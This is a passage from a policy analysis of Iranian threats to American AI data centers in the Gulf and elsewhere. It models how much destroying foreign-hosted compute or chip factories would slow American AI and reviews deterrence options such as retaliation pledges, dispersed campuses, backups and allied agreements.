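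G42 also has much to lose in the United States. In May 2025 it had four times as much computing capacity there as in the UAE, according to Semafor's *UAE’s biggest data center firm eyes US expansion* (2025). That capacity could make the UAE less dependent on computers within range of Iran, but it also gives Washington another way to punish a break.

As with money sunk in a military base, what a host has already spent on a campus drops out of the decision, and only the income still to come matters. Let x be the chance of an attack if the host keeps the data centers, y the chance if it gives them up, and D the damage an attack would do to the host. Let N be the future income it would lose, after running costs, and G the value of the American chips and protection it would lose. Giving them up pays only if

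(x − y) × D > N + G

In an invented example, D is 100 and x is 30 percent. For a finished campus, N is 12 and G is 10, so refusing has to reduce the host's expected damage by more than 22. If there would still be a 25 percent chance of Iran attacking because of American bases and other targets, refusing reduces the expected damage by only 5, and the host keeps the campus. If refusing removed the danger completely, the reduction would be 30, and the host would be better off expelling the campus. Iran's assurance that it would not attack a host that refused therefore matters as much as its threat, and its attacks on airports, hotels and gas plants in 2026 made such an assurance hard to believe.

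An unfinished project is easier to give up than a finished one. Suppose the host still has to spend 9 to build a campus that would later earn 12, so N is 3. If the United States would hardly punish a delay, G might be 1. The host then loses 4 by postponing the project, so the same small reduction in danger, worth 5, justifies the delay. South Korea made a similar choice when it kept its existing THAAD battery and ruled out adding more.

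A host has less reason to refuse if an American company owns the data center and bears most of the loss, because D is then smaller for the host. But the Gulf states are paying for much of their own AI construction. Experts who doubted Rezaei's prediction of an American collapse told CNN that attacks could do considerable financial damage to the Gulf countries, according to IBTimes UK's *Iran's Security Chief Threatens to Strike US Data Centres* (2026).

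American protection could lose value even if Iran's threats stayed the same. If Washington ran short of interceptors, or refused more requests like Saudi Arabia's in September, G would fall and neutrality would look more attractive. A host that chose neutrality would probably not announce it, for fear of angering the United States. It could approve new sites more slowly and blame the shortage of transformers, so people outside the government might not know that Iranian pressure had worked.

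## How much destroying foreign-hosted compute would slow American AI

A rival could try to slow American AI by destroying American data centers in Japan, Europe or the Gulf, where they remain despite Iran's threats. Even if it destroyed every foreign site at once, the delay would probably be less than three months on current figures. The attack would remove only the share of American compute that is abroad, and American companies are adding machines fast enough to soon make up the loss.

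### How much of the compute is abroad

In *Geopolitics of AI*, the research institute Epoch AI uses customs and production records to estimate that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. That leaves about 18 percent for the rest of the world. Carnegie Endowment researchers Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, put the American share of high-performance AI compute at about 75 percent in 2025 and the European Union's at less than 5 percent. All of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together appear to hold less computing power than one Amazon campus in New Carlisle, Indiana. In May 2025 Epoch AI described Japan's role as marginal.

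These figures cover everyone's chips, including those used to recommend videos or owned by foreign governments. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five American developers with the most compute together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The table measures their compute in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

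| Developer | Compute at the end of 2025 | What is known about its location |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million | More than 200 of its 1,900 megawatts in Abilene, Texas |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | About 500,000 in New Carlisle, Indiana |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | About 550,000 in Memphis, Tennessee |
| Google DeepMind | Probably under half of Google's 4 to 5 million | No public breakdown by country |
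| Meta's AI lab | Part of Meta's 2.3 million | No public breakdown by country |

Nobody outside the companies knows how much of this compute is abroad. If the developers' machines were spread like all AI compute outside China, the foreign share would be 18/(72 + 18), or 20 percent. The true figure is probably lower, because the five sites Epoch AI lists as the world's largest by computing power are all in the United States. The biggest foreign site it has named, in Malaysia, has 473 megawatts, less than half as much as New Carlisle. A site's location does not show whose work runs there, however. Some of the chips counted in third countries may have gone on to China, since Epoch found trade patterns consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling through Malaysia.

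A reasonable working estimate is that 10 percent of American frontier compute is abroad, with 5 and 20 percent as low and high cases. This is a judgment that could be wrong, because public data are incomplete. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that its database of individual sites covered only 44 percent of the world's AI compute in September 2026. Developers also rent most of their machines from cloud companies, which rarely disclose where each customer's work runs.

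Much more computing power is planned abroad than is operating there. CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* says that Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE were aiming for 8 to 10 gigawatts across announced projects. The first phase of Stargate UAE is only 0.2 gigawatts. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that chips usually arrive at the end of construction. A strike on an unfinished campus would therefore destroy little computing power. The owner would lose buildings and electrical equipment but could send the chips to another site with power.

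### Training, research and serving users

Developers use compute to train new models, to run the experiments that lead to them, and to serve users, which is called inference. The foreign share is probably higher for inference than for the other two, because inference benefits from being near users, but nobody can say how much higher. Brookings notes that reliable data on how compute is divided among these uses is hard to obtain, and that experts disagree even about the trend. The International Energy Agency says that AI's energy use has shifted decisively from training to inference, while a 2025 report by Epoch and the Electric Power Research Institute found it unclear which way the balance is moving.

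A developer can also choose which work to cut. Suppose it has 100 units of compute, with 60 for training and research and 40 for users, and an attack destroys 20 units abroad that mostly served users. If the developer keeps all 60 units for training and research, the compute for users falls from 40 units to 20, and its next model arrives on time. If it keeps 40 units for users instead, only 40 remain for training and research. That could delay research by months even though the attack hit few research machines.

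### From lost chips to lost time

Let today's stock of compute be 1, and let it grow by a factor g each year, so that after t years it is gᵗ. A strike destroys a share s of today's stock, but the planned additions still arrive. The stock after t years is then gᵗ − s. Without the strike it would reach m times today's level when gᵗ = m, and with the strike it gets there when gᵗ = m + s. The delay in years is

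ln(1 + s/m) / ln g

If compute triples each year and a strike destroys 20 percent of today's total, regaining today's level takes about 61 days. Reaching three times today's level takes only 21 days longer than planned, because the lost chips would by then be a smaller share of the total.

The loss might also continue. If companies abandoned foreign sites and built nothing to replace them, every later addition would shrink by the same share. The whole growth path would be lower by s, and the delay would be

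ln(1/(1 − s)) / ln g

which is about 74 days with the same numbers, whatever the target.

Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. The total stock grew faster, tripling in 2025, but its growth will settle at 2.5 times a year if sales keep growing at that rate. This makes 2.5 a sensible and slightly pessimistic value for g. The table gives the delay in days.

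| Share destroyed, s | Regaining today's stock | Reaching three times today's stock | Whole growth path lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 7 | 20 |
| 10% | 38 | 13 | 42 |
| 20% | 73 | 26 | 89 |

An attacker that could reach only the Gulf would achieve less. Some forecasters expect OpenAI to have 5 to 6 gigawatts of compute by the end of 2026. If it were using all of Stargate UAE's first phase, it would lose 3 to 4 percent of its compute if the site were destroyed. At OpenAI's recent growth rate of about four times a year, that is nine or ten days of growth.

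The formulas treat all chips as interchangeable, but they aren't. A company that lost the only cluster large enough for a particular training run could wait much longer than the average suggests. But AI itself would be delayed less than compute, because researchers keep finding ways to get more from the surviving chips. Growth in the total stock would also make slow rebuilding matter less. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large American data center takes about 24 months from approval to operation. By then, at current growth, the total stock would be about six times as large, and the missing 20 percent would amount to roughly 3 percent of it.

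### A simulation of much larger attacks

A published simulation of missile strikes on American and Chinese compute covers attacks far larger than would be possible against foreign sites alone. It measures progress in "effective compute," which combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of the software, so halving the calculations an algorithm needs counts the same as doubling the hardware. The simulation forecasts each country's hardware, subtracts what the strikes destroy, and assumes that software improves faster when researchers have more hardware. It then compares when each country would have enough effective compute for an AI that outperforms human AI researchers, and for superintelligence.

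| Attack | Effect on the defender's progress |
|---|---|
| Largest data centers, holding 50 to 90 percent of national compute | Very little delay |
| Chip factories only | Peak delay nearly ten times as long, but only if the attack comes early |
| Data centers and chip factories | Similar peak delay, useful over a longer period |
| Both, then 90 percent of new compute every month | Longest delay |

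In the simulation, extensive attacks delayed superintelligence by roughly one to five years. No attack in the final year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three years. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction relies on the threat of sabotage to hold rivals back indefinitely. These results suggest that destroying compute alone could not do that if the defender was determined to continue.

In the simulation, the defender nearly cancels the effect of the combined attack on data centers and factories by pooling its surviving compute. The government gives nine-tenths of all remaining and future compute to the leading company, which uses it only for AI research. Before the attack, this company has 15 percent of its country's compute and spends 37 percent of that on customers, which leaves about 9.5 percent of national compute for research. If an attack destroys 90 percent of the country's compute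 and the company receives nine-tenths of the rest, it has 9 percent of the original total. After an attack on factories alone, pooling could even give the company more research compute than it would have had in peacetime. But its competitors would lose most of their compute and its customers would lose service, and a government might not be willing to impose that.

The simulation assumes that the defender keeps paying for new data centers despite the attacks, but private investors might refuse and leave the government to pay. It also assumes that software progress accelerates as AI improves, which nobody has yet established at the scale required. If software improved more slowly, lost hardware would matter more. The results depend on the percentage of compute destroyed and don't show how many missiles that would take. An attacker would have to hit several dozen sites, many with more than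 one building or power connection.

The simulation does not model foreign sites separately. Its smallest attack on data centers achieves little, even though it destroys half of a country's compute, well above the 20 percent that American developers might have abroad.

### Why chip factories matter more

Most of the compute that companies will use in a few years does not exist yet. If the stock of compute grows 2.5 times a year, the chips running today will make up only 16 percent of it in two years. An attack on chip factories can therefore reduce future compute more than an attack on data centers, because it can prevent most of the other 84 percent from being made.

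The factories are also fewer and harder to replace. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. In the simulation, no more than about ten leading plants make and package the chips, and destroying them would probably eliminate over 90 percent of new compute for years. CNAS (2026) says that chip supply was already limiting construction in 2026 and that new manufacturing capacity takes years to build.

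If only a fraction h of each planned addition arrives, the stock after t years is 1 + h(gᵗ − 1) times today's, where g is the planned annual growth factor. With g at 2.5 and h at 0.1, the stock takes about 3.3 years to triple instead of 1.2. That delay is more than two years, compared with 26 days for destroying 20 percent of today's chips.

An attack on chip factories loses much of its value once the defender has installed enough chips to reach its goal. A rival would therefore have to strike early, before it had clear evidence that the American project was dangerous. China would also hurt itself, because its developers rely on foreign chips, including smuggled ones. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply disruptions as the United States.

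### Lost revenue, rebuilding and frightened investors

A strike on a foreign data center could also slow American AI by leaving less money for research. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt site with recent Nvidia chips earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, so losing 200 megawatts would cost nearly $400 million a month. That loss would fall first on the owner renting out the machines, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. By comparison, OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, or more than $4 billion a month. A developer would suffer more if customers stopped trusting its service, but in March Amazon's customers could move to its other regions, so Amazon kept some of the revenue.

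Sending chips to rebuild a damaged site would leave fewer for new sites, but the first formula already includes this loss. The world has the same number of chips whether the replacements go to Abu Dhabi or Texas. The delay would grow only if the replacements sat idle while the site waited for power, or if the owner used them for banks and government offices instead of AI research. Developers would also pay more to rent AI chips, whose hourly price had already risen about 30 percent in 2026.

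Lost investment could slow American AI more than the destruction of the data centers themselves. If frightened investors pulled back and compute grew 2 times instead of 2.5 times in a single year, American AI would lose 89 days, as much as in the worst case in the earlier table. There is some reason to worry about this, because Gulf governments had committed roughly $2.5 trillion to US-linked technology, according to CSIS, and an Emirati fund, MGX, helped found OpenAI's Stargate project. The Week's *Could the Iran war pop the AI bubble?* cites a Bloomberg warning that the war could destabilize this funding and make energy more expensive. In June, Epoch AI projected that the capital spending of five large American technology companies would exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter of 2026, which would make them more dependent on outside money.

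So far, the war seems to have affected where investors want to build more than whether they want to build. In Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026), Joe Dominguez, who runs the American power company Constellation, doubted that anyone would insure a $20 billion data center in the Middle East when a $5,000 drone could destroy it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that puts the price of war insurance in the Gulf at $5 million for $100 million of cover, a nineteen-fold rise. At that rate, fully insuring a $20 billion data center would cost $1 billion, if insurers were willing to sell that much cover.

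Phillips-Robins and colleagues also modeled how the war would affect returns on an Emirati data center. Returns would be 1.7 percent lower than on an American one if a short war delayed construction by six months, and 7.8 percent lower if a long war delayed it by a year. Losses of this size give investors good reason to build elsewhere but little reason to abandon AI. The World Economic Forum (2026) likewise expects a lasting slowdown in the Gulf, with some investment moving to safer places.

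Shortly after the war began, The Information reported that financing for AI was still available. In *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026), Epoch AI judged in April that even a prolonged closure of the Strait of Hormuz could slow the construction of AI data centers but would probably not derail it. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, argues that the strikes on Amazon were meant to make investors hesitate but failed to do so. These are early judgments, and a second round of strikes on larger and more expensive sites might frighten investors more.

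### Rezaei's prediction of an economic collapse

When Mohsen Rezaei threatened American data centers in November, he predicted a massive fall in the US stock market and a crisis worse than 1929. CNN put the claim to about six analysts. They expected serious regional damage if the attacks were widespread and sustained, but no American collapse, according to Știrile ProTV's *Iranul amenință centrele de date din Golf*, a Romanian account of CNN's report.

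Jonathan Hjembo of the research firm TeleGeography said that only 3 percent of the world's commercial data centers are in the Middle East and that networks can route around the loss of any one of them. Masha Kotkin of CSIS said that hitting unfinished sites in the Gulf would hurt the Gulf economies more than the American economy. Verineia Codrean of the consultancy EUROATLAS thought serious disruption in the region was plausible but found no evidence that the whole American market would collapse.

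The analysts worried more about undersea cables than about the data center buildings. Six cable systems run through the Strait of Hormuz, close together in Omani waters, so an attacker might cut several at once. They carry less than 1 percent of the world's international bandwidth, but without a connection even an undamaged data center cannot serve customers abroad. Repair ships would need insurance and some assurance that nobody would fire on them. Codrean warned that several coordinated breaks could divert more traffic than the alternative routes can carry.

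Rezaei predicted a panic, which is a broader claim than much of this section addresses. Share prices can fall much further than the physical damage would justify, and AI is now large enough for such a fall to matter. Investment in AI data centers, hardware and networks came to 1.4 percent of American output in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI.

Still, his comparison is hard to defend. American output fell by about a quarter after 1929. If all that AI investment stopped, the direct loss would be 1.4 percent of output, so falling share prices and bank losses would have to account for almost all the rest of a comparable decline. The March strikes did not cause anything like this, although they hit ordinary cloud sites during a war that was already worrying investors. Stephen N R notes that Rezaei offered no evidence that Iran could do damage on the scale he described. Another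 attack could cause a sharp fall in technology shares and slow American AI by discouraging investors, but that is much less severe than a second Depression.

### When the location of data centers would matter more

American companies could build so much abroad that these estimates no longer hold. They might do so to get power sooner, which affects their returns more than any other factor in the Carnegie model. The United States ranks second of ten countries in that model, but an extra year's delay in getting power would drop it to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India.

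The slowdown would depend as much on where developers moved their work as on how much they moved abroad. If they spread it over Finland, Canada and India, an attacker would have to strike three countries, two of them in NATO, to destroy it all. The danger is greater if a large share is in one region within a single rival's reach. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic each had 12 gigawatts in a few years, and 9 of the combined 24 gigawatts were in the Gulf, where states plan to build about that much in total. Destroying the Gulf sites would remove 37.5 percent of the two companies' compute. At today's growth rate, they would need about four months to recover.

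Recovery would take longer if compute growth slowed, which it probably will. Epoch AI argues that the leading developers cannot keep quadrupling their compute each year for much longer unless AI transforms the economy, because annual spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion. If compute grew only 1.5-fold a year, recovering from the same attack would take more than nine months. Slower growth makes existing machines more valuable as targets, so a campus hardly worth attacking today could become worth attacking later, even with no added chips.

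One company could also be far more exposed than American AI as a whole. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had up to half of its compute on the Indiana campus. A developer that lost that much at one foreign site would need more than five months to recover at a growth factor of 2.5. Other American companies would keep working, so the country would lose little time unless that developer was far ahead of the rest. But a rival that thought the leading developer was a few months from a decisive breakthrough might see a five-month delay as very valuable.

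## How deterrence could be extended to data centers abroad

On current figures, a rival that destroyed every American data center abroad would delay American AI by less than three months, so a modest threat, or a modest cut in the damage it could do, might make such an attack not worth the risk. Attackers with other aims, such as Iran in March, are harder to deter. Analysts have proposed several ways to protect data centers abroad, but governments had adopted few by December 2026.

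### A promise to retaliate

The most direct proposal comes from *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* by Emily Harding, who runs the technology and intelligence program at CSIS. She wants Washington to announce that it will view an attack on the assets of critical American companies as an attack on the United States. Washington would not name the companies, and it would answer the first test of this policy with "decisive force."

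The announcement would make it harder for a president to say, as Trump did after Abqaiq, that the attack "wasn't an attack on us." But the promise would apply to the company rather than the host country. It would cover an Amazon building in the UAE but not an Emirati gas plant next door, so the UAE would face the same risk as Amazon with a weaker American promise.

An attacker might also not believe the announcement. American companies own hundreds of data centers abroad, hackers probe them constantly, and Harding does not say how much damage would bring a response. If a president let the first serious attack pass, the announcement would have done more harm than saying nothing. If the president used decisive force after a strike that killed nobody, many governments would call it disproportionate.

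Six months before Iran's strikes, the cloud engineer Rough (2025) proposed in *Data Centers on the 21st Century Battlefield* that American military doctrine distinguish more clearly between routine cyber intrusions and attacks that would justify military force. This would make the deterrent promise narrower and more believable, but an attacker that escalates in small steps could use a published threshold to judge how far it can safely go.

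Neither writer sets out responses to a strike that kills nobody, but past American actions suggest some. In the table, the figures for harm to the attacker are invented, and the strike is worth 4 to the attacker, as in the earlier examples.

| Response | Past example | Cost to the attacker, C | Chance of a response needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| More sanctions | Iran's central bank, 2019 | 2 | Cannot deter, even if certain |
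| Cyberattack on the attacker's military | Reported operation against Iranian propaganda, 2019 | 5 | 80% |
| Destroying one site after warning its staff to leave | Iranian platform, 1987 | 10 | 40% |
| Attacks on warships and their crews | Operation Praying Mantis, 1988 | 50 | 8% |

The milder responses are more credible, but they deter only if the attacker thinks they are very likely. Combining the first three would inflict a loss of 17 on the attacker and lower the probability needed for deterrence to about 24 percent. Washington could make such a package more likely by preparing it in advance and agreeing with the host country on which bases it could use. Destroying one comparable site after a warning seems the best match for an attack on an empty building, though the 1987 example did not stop Iran from laying mines.

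No promise of this kind would have had much effect in March 2026, when Iran was already under American bombardment.

### Whether to name the protected sites

If a president has publicly named a data center, he will find it harder to dismiss its destruction as a company's commercial loss. An attacker also has less reason to expect Washington to stay out. Harding prefers to leave the companies unnamed, because that extends some protection to all of them without obliging the president to fight for any one of them.

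Companies may not want a list either. The Intercept notes that they avoid saying exactly where their Pentagon facilities are, since any country at war with the United States would have reason to attack those facilities. A large campus is harder to keep secret. The location of Stargate UAE, near Al Dhafra Air Base, was not public knowledge until Iran's April video showed it. Two people later confirmed the location to Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

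The greater drawback of listing protected sites is that it can leave an attacker free to hit others. Congressman Les Aspin saw this problem in the protection of eleven Kuwaiti tankers, which left Iran free to attack other ships. Suppose hitting a campus is worth 4 to the attacker, a second large site 3, and an ordinary cloud site 2. If hitting an unlisted site carries a 5 percent chance of a response that does 50 in harm, the attacker's expected loss is 2.5. If Washington lists only the campus, the attacker can still expect to gain 0.5 by hitting the second site. Listing both would leave no unlisted site worth hitting.

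If Washington lists the sites it promises to protect, the list has to include every site valuable enough to attack, which may be too many for the promise to remain believable. Washington could avoid publishing addresses by instead describing a class, such as every American-operated site above a certain electrical capacity. An attacker could still turn to the substations and cables that serve those sites, unless the promise covered them too.

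### The UAE's redesigned campus

Deterrence by denial aims to make an attack less likely to succeed, so it does not depend on whether anyone believes an American promise. The largest known attempt is in the UAE, where officials began to review their plans for AI infrastructure soon after Iran's first attacks. The original plan was for a single 5-gigawatt campus covering 26 square kilometers in Abu Dhabi. In September, four of six unnamed sources who spoke to Reuters said it would probably become a network of data centers across the country.

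The first phase, the 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE, would stay where it is, with changes to protect it from air attack. Officials were considering building some later sites underground and putting the most sensitive data, including the military's, inside mountains. Most of the UAE is flat desert, so the mountain sites would have to be in the north and northeast. One source also mentioned blast-resistant concrete and more backup power and cooling.

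Much of this remains unconfirmed. Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to approval, or how it would affect the cost and schedule. G42, which leads the project, said that work was going as planned and that the details were under "continuous review." Reports also differ on the original price. Reuters gives $30 billion for the first phase alone, while *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (The National, 2026) gives more than $30 billion for the whole campus.

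Suppose an attack on a single campus has an even chance of shutting it all down by destroying its power connections. The expected loss is half the capacity. If that capacity were split among ten equal sites, and the same weapons divided among them had a 20 percent chance of shutting down each one, the expected loss would fall to a fifth. But the chance of losing at least one site would rise to 89 percent, assuming the sites fail independently. Dispersal would therefore hinder a rival trying to slow American AI but help an attacker who wants publicity from a photograph of a burning data center.

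Dispersing the chips also makes them less useful for training. Chips in a training cluster exchange data continuously, and Clubic's *Guerre en Iran* explains that longer distances add delay and make them work together less efficiently. Training runs then take longer, and the same budget gets less computing done. Dispersal affects serving users much less, because different sites can answer different requests.

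If the campus were split across several sites, each would need its own power, cooling and guards. At full size, the campus could use as much electricity as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). The grid would have to carry that power to many places instead of one. All the sites would still be within range of Iranian drones, as Amazon's availability zones are, but moving later phases away from Al Dhafra would at least reduce the danger from weapons aimed at the air base.

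Air defenses could stop some weapons. Three of Reuters' sources said that the redesign included interceptors and electronic jamming. But if 20 drones attack and the defenses have a 90 percent chance of stopping each one, the chance that at least one gets through is 88 percent, and one may be enough if it hits a transformer. The Pentagon has not yet applied the thinking behind Golden Dome, the American missile-defense program, to AI data centers, and *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* (Balents, 2026) argues that it should.

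### Keeping copies in other countries

An owner can reduce the damage more cheaply by keeping copies abroad. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* cites a September notice in which Amazon said that most customers had resumed work in other regions using backups or data they could still reach. In Semafor's *Gulf AI infrastructure faces its first stress test* (2026), the consultant Jesse Marks proposed contracts that would let customers move critical AI systems to secure sites in allied countries "within minutes of a disruption."

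A customer can realistically move its work to another data center within minutes only if its data is already there. A petabyte, or a million gigabytes, takes about 22 hours to cross a connection that carries 100 gigabits a second. The customer therefore has to pay for a second set of storage, keep it up to date, and reserve machines that can take over the work. Without reserved machines, it will compete for spare capacity with everyone else moving their work because of the same attack, as Amazon's customers began to do in March.

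When the war began, Saudi Arabia and the UAE were studying "digital embassies," in which one country stores data in another but keeps its own laws in force over that data. This arrangement might ease the conflict with laws that require data to stay in its home country. Semafor noted that the plans could also protect against attack, though governments had not designed them for that purpose.

Copies do little for the host, which is left with a damaged building and a damaged reputation.

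### Which work to put where

Washington could also reduce the danger by keeping the most valuable work out of exposed countries. In August 2026, Brookings researchers asked which assets and workloads could go in which jurisdictions, and on what conditions, rejecting a single rule for or against building abroad. The answer depends on the kind of computing, who owns and operates the site, the host's laws, its ability to protect the building, and how closely its aims match those of the United States. The researchers also asked which weaknesses technology, contracts or diplomacy could fix, and planned nine months of papers to answer these questions.

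For the Gulf, the answers to these questions favor placing training and user services in different locations. Frontier training does not need to be near users, so it belongs in the United States or a well-protected ally. A service for people in Abu Dhabi can stay there, since another region can take over if it fails. Brookings groups inference used to develop new models with training, so the location of work should depend on its purpose as well as on whether it is training or inference. Even a site that only serves users may hold a copy of the model's weights, which a spy could steal without damaging anything.

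Rough wants the government's most important computing to stay in hardened facilities on American soil. Some of it already does. The Intercept lists Oracle facilities in Chicago, Phoenix and Virginia, as well as Microsoft's cloud regions for the Pentagon.

A treaty ally can still be exposed to attack. The United States has made a much stronger defense commitment to Japan than to the UAE, but China could fire missiles at Japan in a war over Taiwan. Finland is in NATO but borders Russia. Canada is a treaty ally and is far from any likely attacker, so on security grounds alone it is a better choice for a large training cluster.

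The host may not accept being limited to routine work. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centers in return for Nvidia chips and other American technology, and it would have less reason to keep that bargain under such a limit. A rival may also doubt that the limit is being followed, because an owner can often switch the same chips from serving users to training. Inspections could help, but the owner would have to let outsiders see what its machines were doing.

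Building data centers in the United States also meets local opposition. By November 20, voters had supported limits on them in 53 of 54 local ballot measures, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026). After Iran's security chief threatened American data centers in November, some Americans on X sent him the addresses of local ones, as Tom's Hardware's *Iran threatens to attack AI data centers* reports, though many were presumably joking.

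President Trump threatened on November 20 to put "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers abroad. He said China would otherwise "take all of them" and singled out a proposed site in Finland (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He gave no rate or starting date and said he had not yet told his officials.

A tax like this would leave attackers with fewer American targets abroad. But as Trump described it, the tax would not distinguish Finland from the UAE, or a local chatbot service from a frontier training run. It could also weaken American influence over host countries. The National suggests it might speed up Saudi and Emirati efforts to develop their own AI industries.

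### Sharing the responsibility

The San Francisco Declaration of November 15, 2026 is the closest that governments have come to a joint policy. The United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and Britain signed it and agreed to treat the protection of sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure as "a shared endeavor." *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) reports that this infrastructure includes energy and information technology systems, ports and communications networks. One of five proposed working groups would deal with AI security and resilience.

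NDTV's *Amid Nvidia Row, India Joins US Push To Secure AI Supply Chains* reports that Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who convened the signing, said the partners now regarded security as "a shared responsibility." Published accounts of the declaration mention theft, economic coercion and disrupted supplies, but they do not mention any promise to respond together to an armed attack. Saudi Arabia and Bahrain did not sign.

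Governments could still use the working groups to decide, before an attack, who would lend computing capacity, who would send transformers, and what each would say in public. Rough suggests signing joint cyber defense agreements and placing defensive capabilities on allied networks in advance. Harding wants American agencies to share intelligence faster with the companies, which complain that warnings contain too little detail or arrive late.

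Governments could also agree in advance on how to identify an attacker. In the earlier example of an unexplained fire in Japan, there was a 10 percent chance that Washington would treat the damage as an attack covered by the treaty, and the overall chance of a military response was 8.5 percent. If a joint investigation raised the chance of Washington treating the fire as a covered attack to 50 percent, the overall chance of a military response would rise to 22.5 percent. The governments would need to settle who collects the debris, how much intelligence they will share, and how certain they must be of the attacker's identity.

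But better evidence may not produce a response, since Trump has held back after attacks that Iran openly claimed. A formal standard of proof could even give a reluctant ally a respectable reason to wait.

Joint ownership would give more governments an interest in a site, and anyone who damaged it would risk a quarrel with all of them. Stargate UAE already brings together Emirati, American and Japanese companies. A Chinese owner would probably do the most to discourage a Chinese attack, but the UAE's bargain with Washington makes Chinese ownership nearly impossible. Shared ownership can also weaken the response to an attack, because each government may expect another to act first.

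### When protection encourages risk

American protection could create moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss. A host country that expects protection might build a larger campus closer to its enemy, or provoke that enemy more freely. Chiang Kai-shek did something similar when he crowded Quemoy with troops. Companies also have an incentive to take more risk if they expect Washington to defend their buildings or pay for the damage.

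Harding's suggestion that the government act as a backup insurer could make this worse. At the Gulf price quoted after the war began, insuring a $20 billion data center would cost its owner $1 billion. If the government charged a fifth of that, the owner would save $800 million, and its accounts would greatly understate the risk of operating in the Gulf. The government could limit the problem by charging close to the market price and making the owner bear the first part of any loss. It could also insure only companies that keep copies abroad and do not rely on one substation to power all their capacity.

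The patron also fears entrapment, or being dragged into a war over an ally's interests. The political scientist Glenn Snyder argued in 1984 that a patron has to balance this fear against the ally's fear of abandonment, since a firmer promise reduces the fear of abandonment but increases the fear of entrapment. With data centers, the interests at stake may be those of a company's shareholders. Brookings warns that if slow-to-replace training clusters become concentrated abroad, Washington could end up making new security commitments to defend them. It compares this to the world's dependence on Taiwanese chip factories, although it doubts that AI data centers will become so concentrated.

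Michael Beckley found in 2015 that entrapment, in which an ally draws a country into a conflict, had been rare for the United States. He identified only five arguable cases among its conflicts from 1948 to 2010. He credited this partly to loopholes in its commitments and to its habit of avoiding burdensome obligations. His finding is less reassuring about an automatic promise to retaliate for attacks on named data centers than about vague promises, because an automatic promise would close those loopholes.

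Military use can also turn a commercial data center into a lawful target. Balents calls mixing military and commercial workloads a liability, and ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) makes the same criticism of putting military data in shared clouds. Backups may not remove the legal danger. *Clouds of war*, by the UN disarmament research institute UNIDIR, says the military advantage of destroying a data center should not depend on whether its owner has backups.

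The obvious precaution is to keep military and civilian work in separate data centers. SMEX, a digital rights group in Beirut, says that governments, operators and the companies that rent space should take steps to keep data centers from becoming lawful targets. The UAE's idea of putting military data inside mountains could help if it left the civilian sites free of military work. Placing an air-defense battery beside a data center creates another risk, because an enemy may lawfully attack the battery, and missiles aimed at it could hit the data center.

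### What governments had adopted by December 2026

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Separate Pentagon cloud regions in the United States | In use |
| American limits on Chinese companies' access to advanced chips through data centers in third countries | Commerce Department rule, November 2026 |
| San Francisco Declaration | Ten signatories; working groups proposed |
| Dispersed and hardened UAE campus | Under review; no confirmed final plan |
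| Digital embassies for Saudi and Emirati data | Under study in March 2026 |
| Tax on American data centers abroad | Presidential threat without details |
| Retaliation for attacks on critical companies' assets | Proposal |
| American government insurance against war damage | Proposal |
| Rules on which work can go in which country | Research questions from Brookings |

The measures already in force mostly protect secrets and keep advanced chips from China, but they would not stop a drone. Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the UAE government's head of cyber security, said in November that data centers were critical national infrastructure and that protection had to extend to substations and undersea links (Khaleej Times, *UAE's AI build-out depends on a united approach*, 2026), but he announced no new defenses.

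No government is publicly known to have promised military retaliation for an attack on a particular commercial data center. Trump's order on Qatar comes closest because it mentions critical infrastructure.
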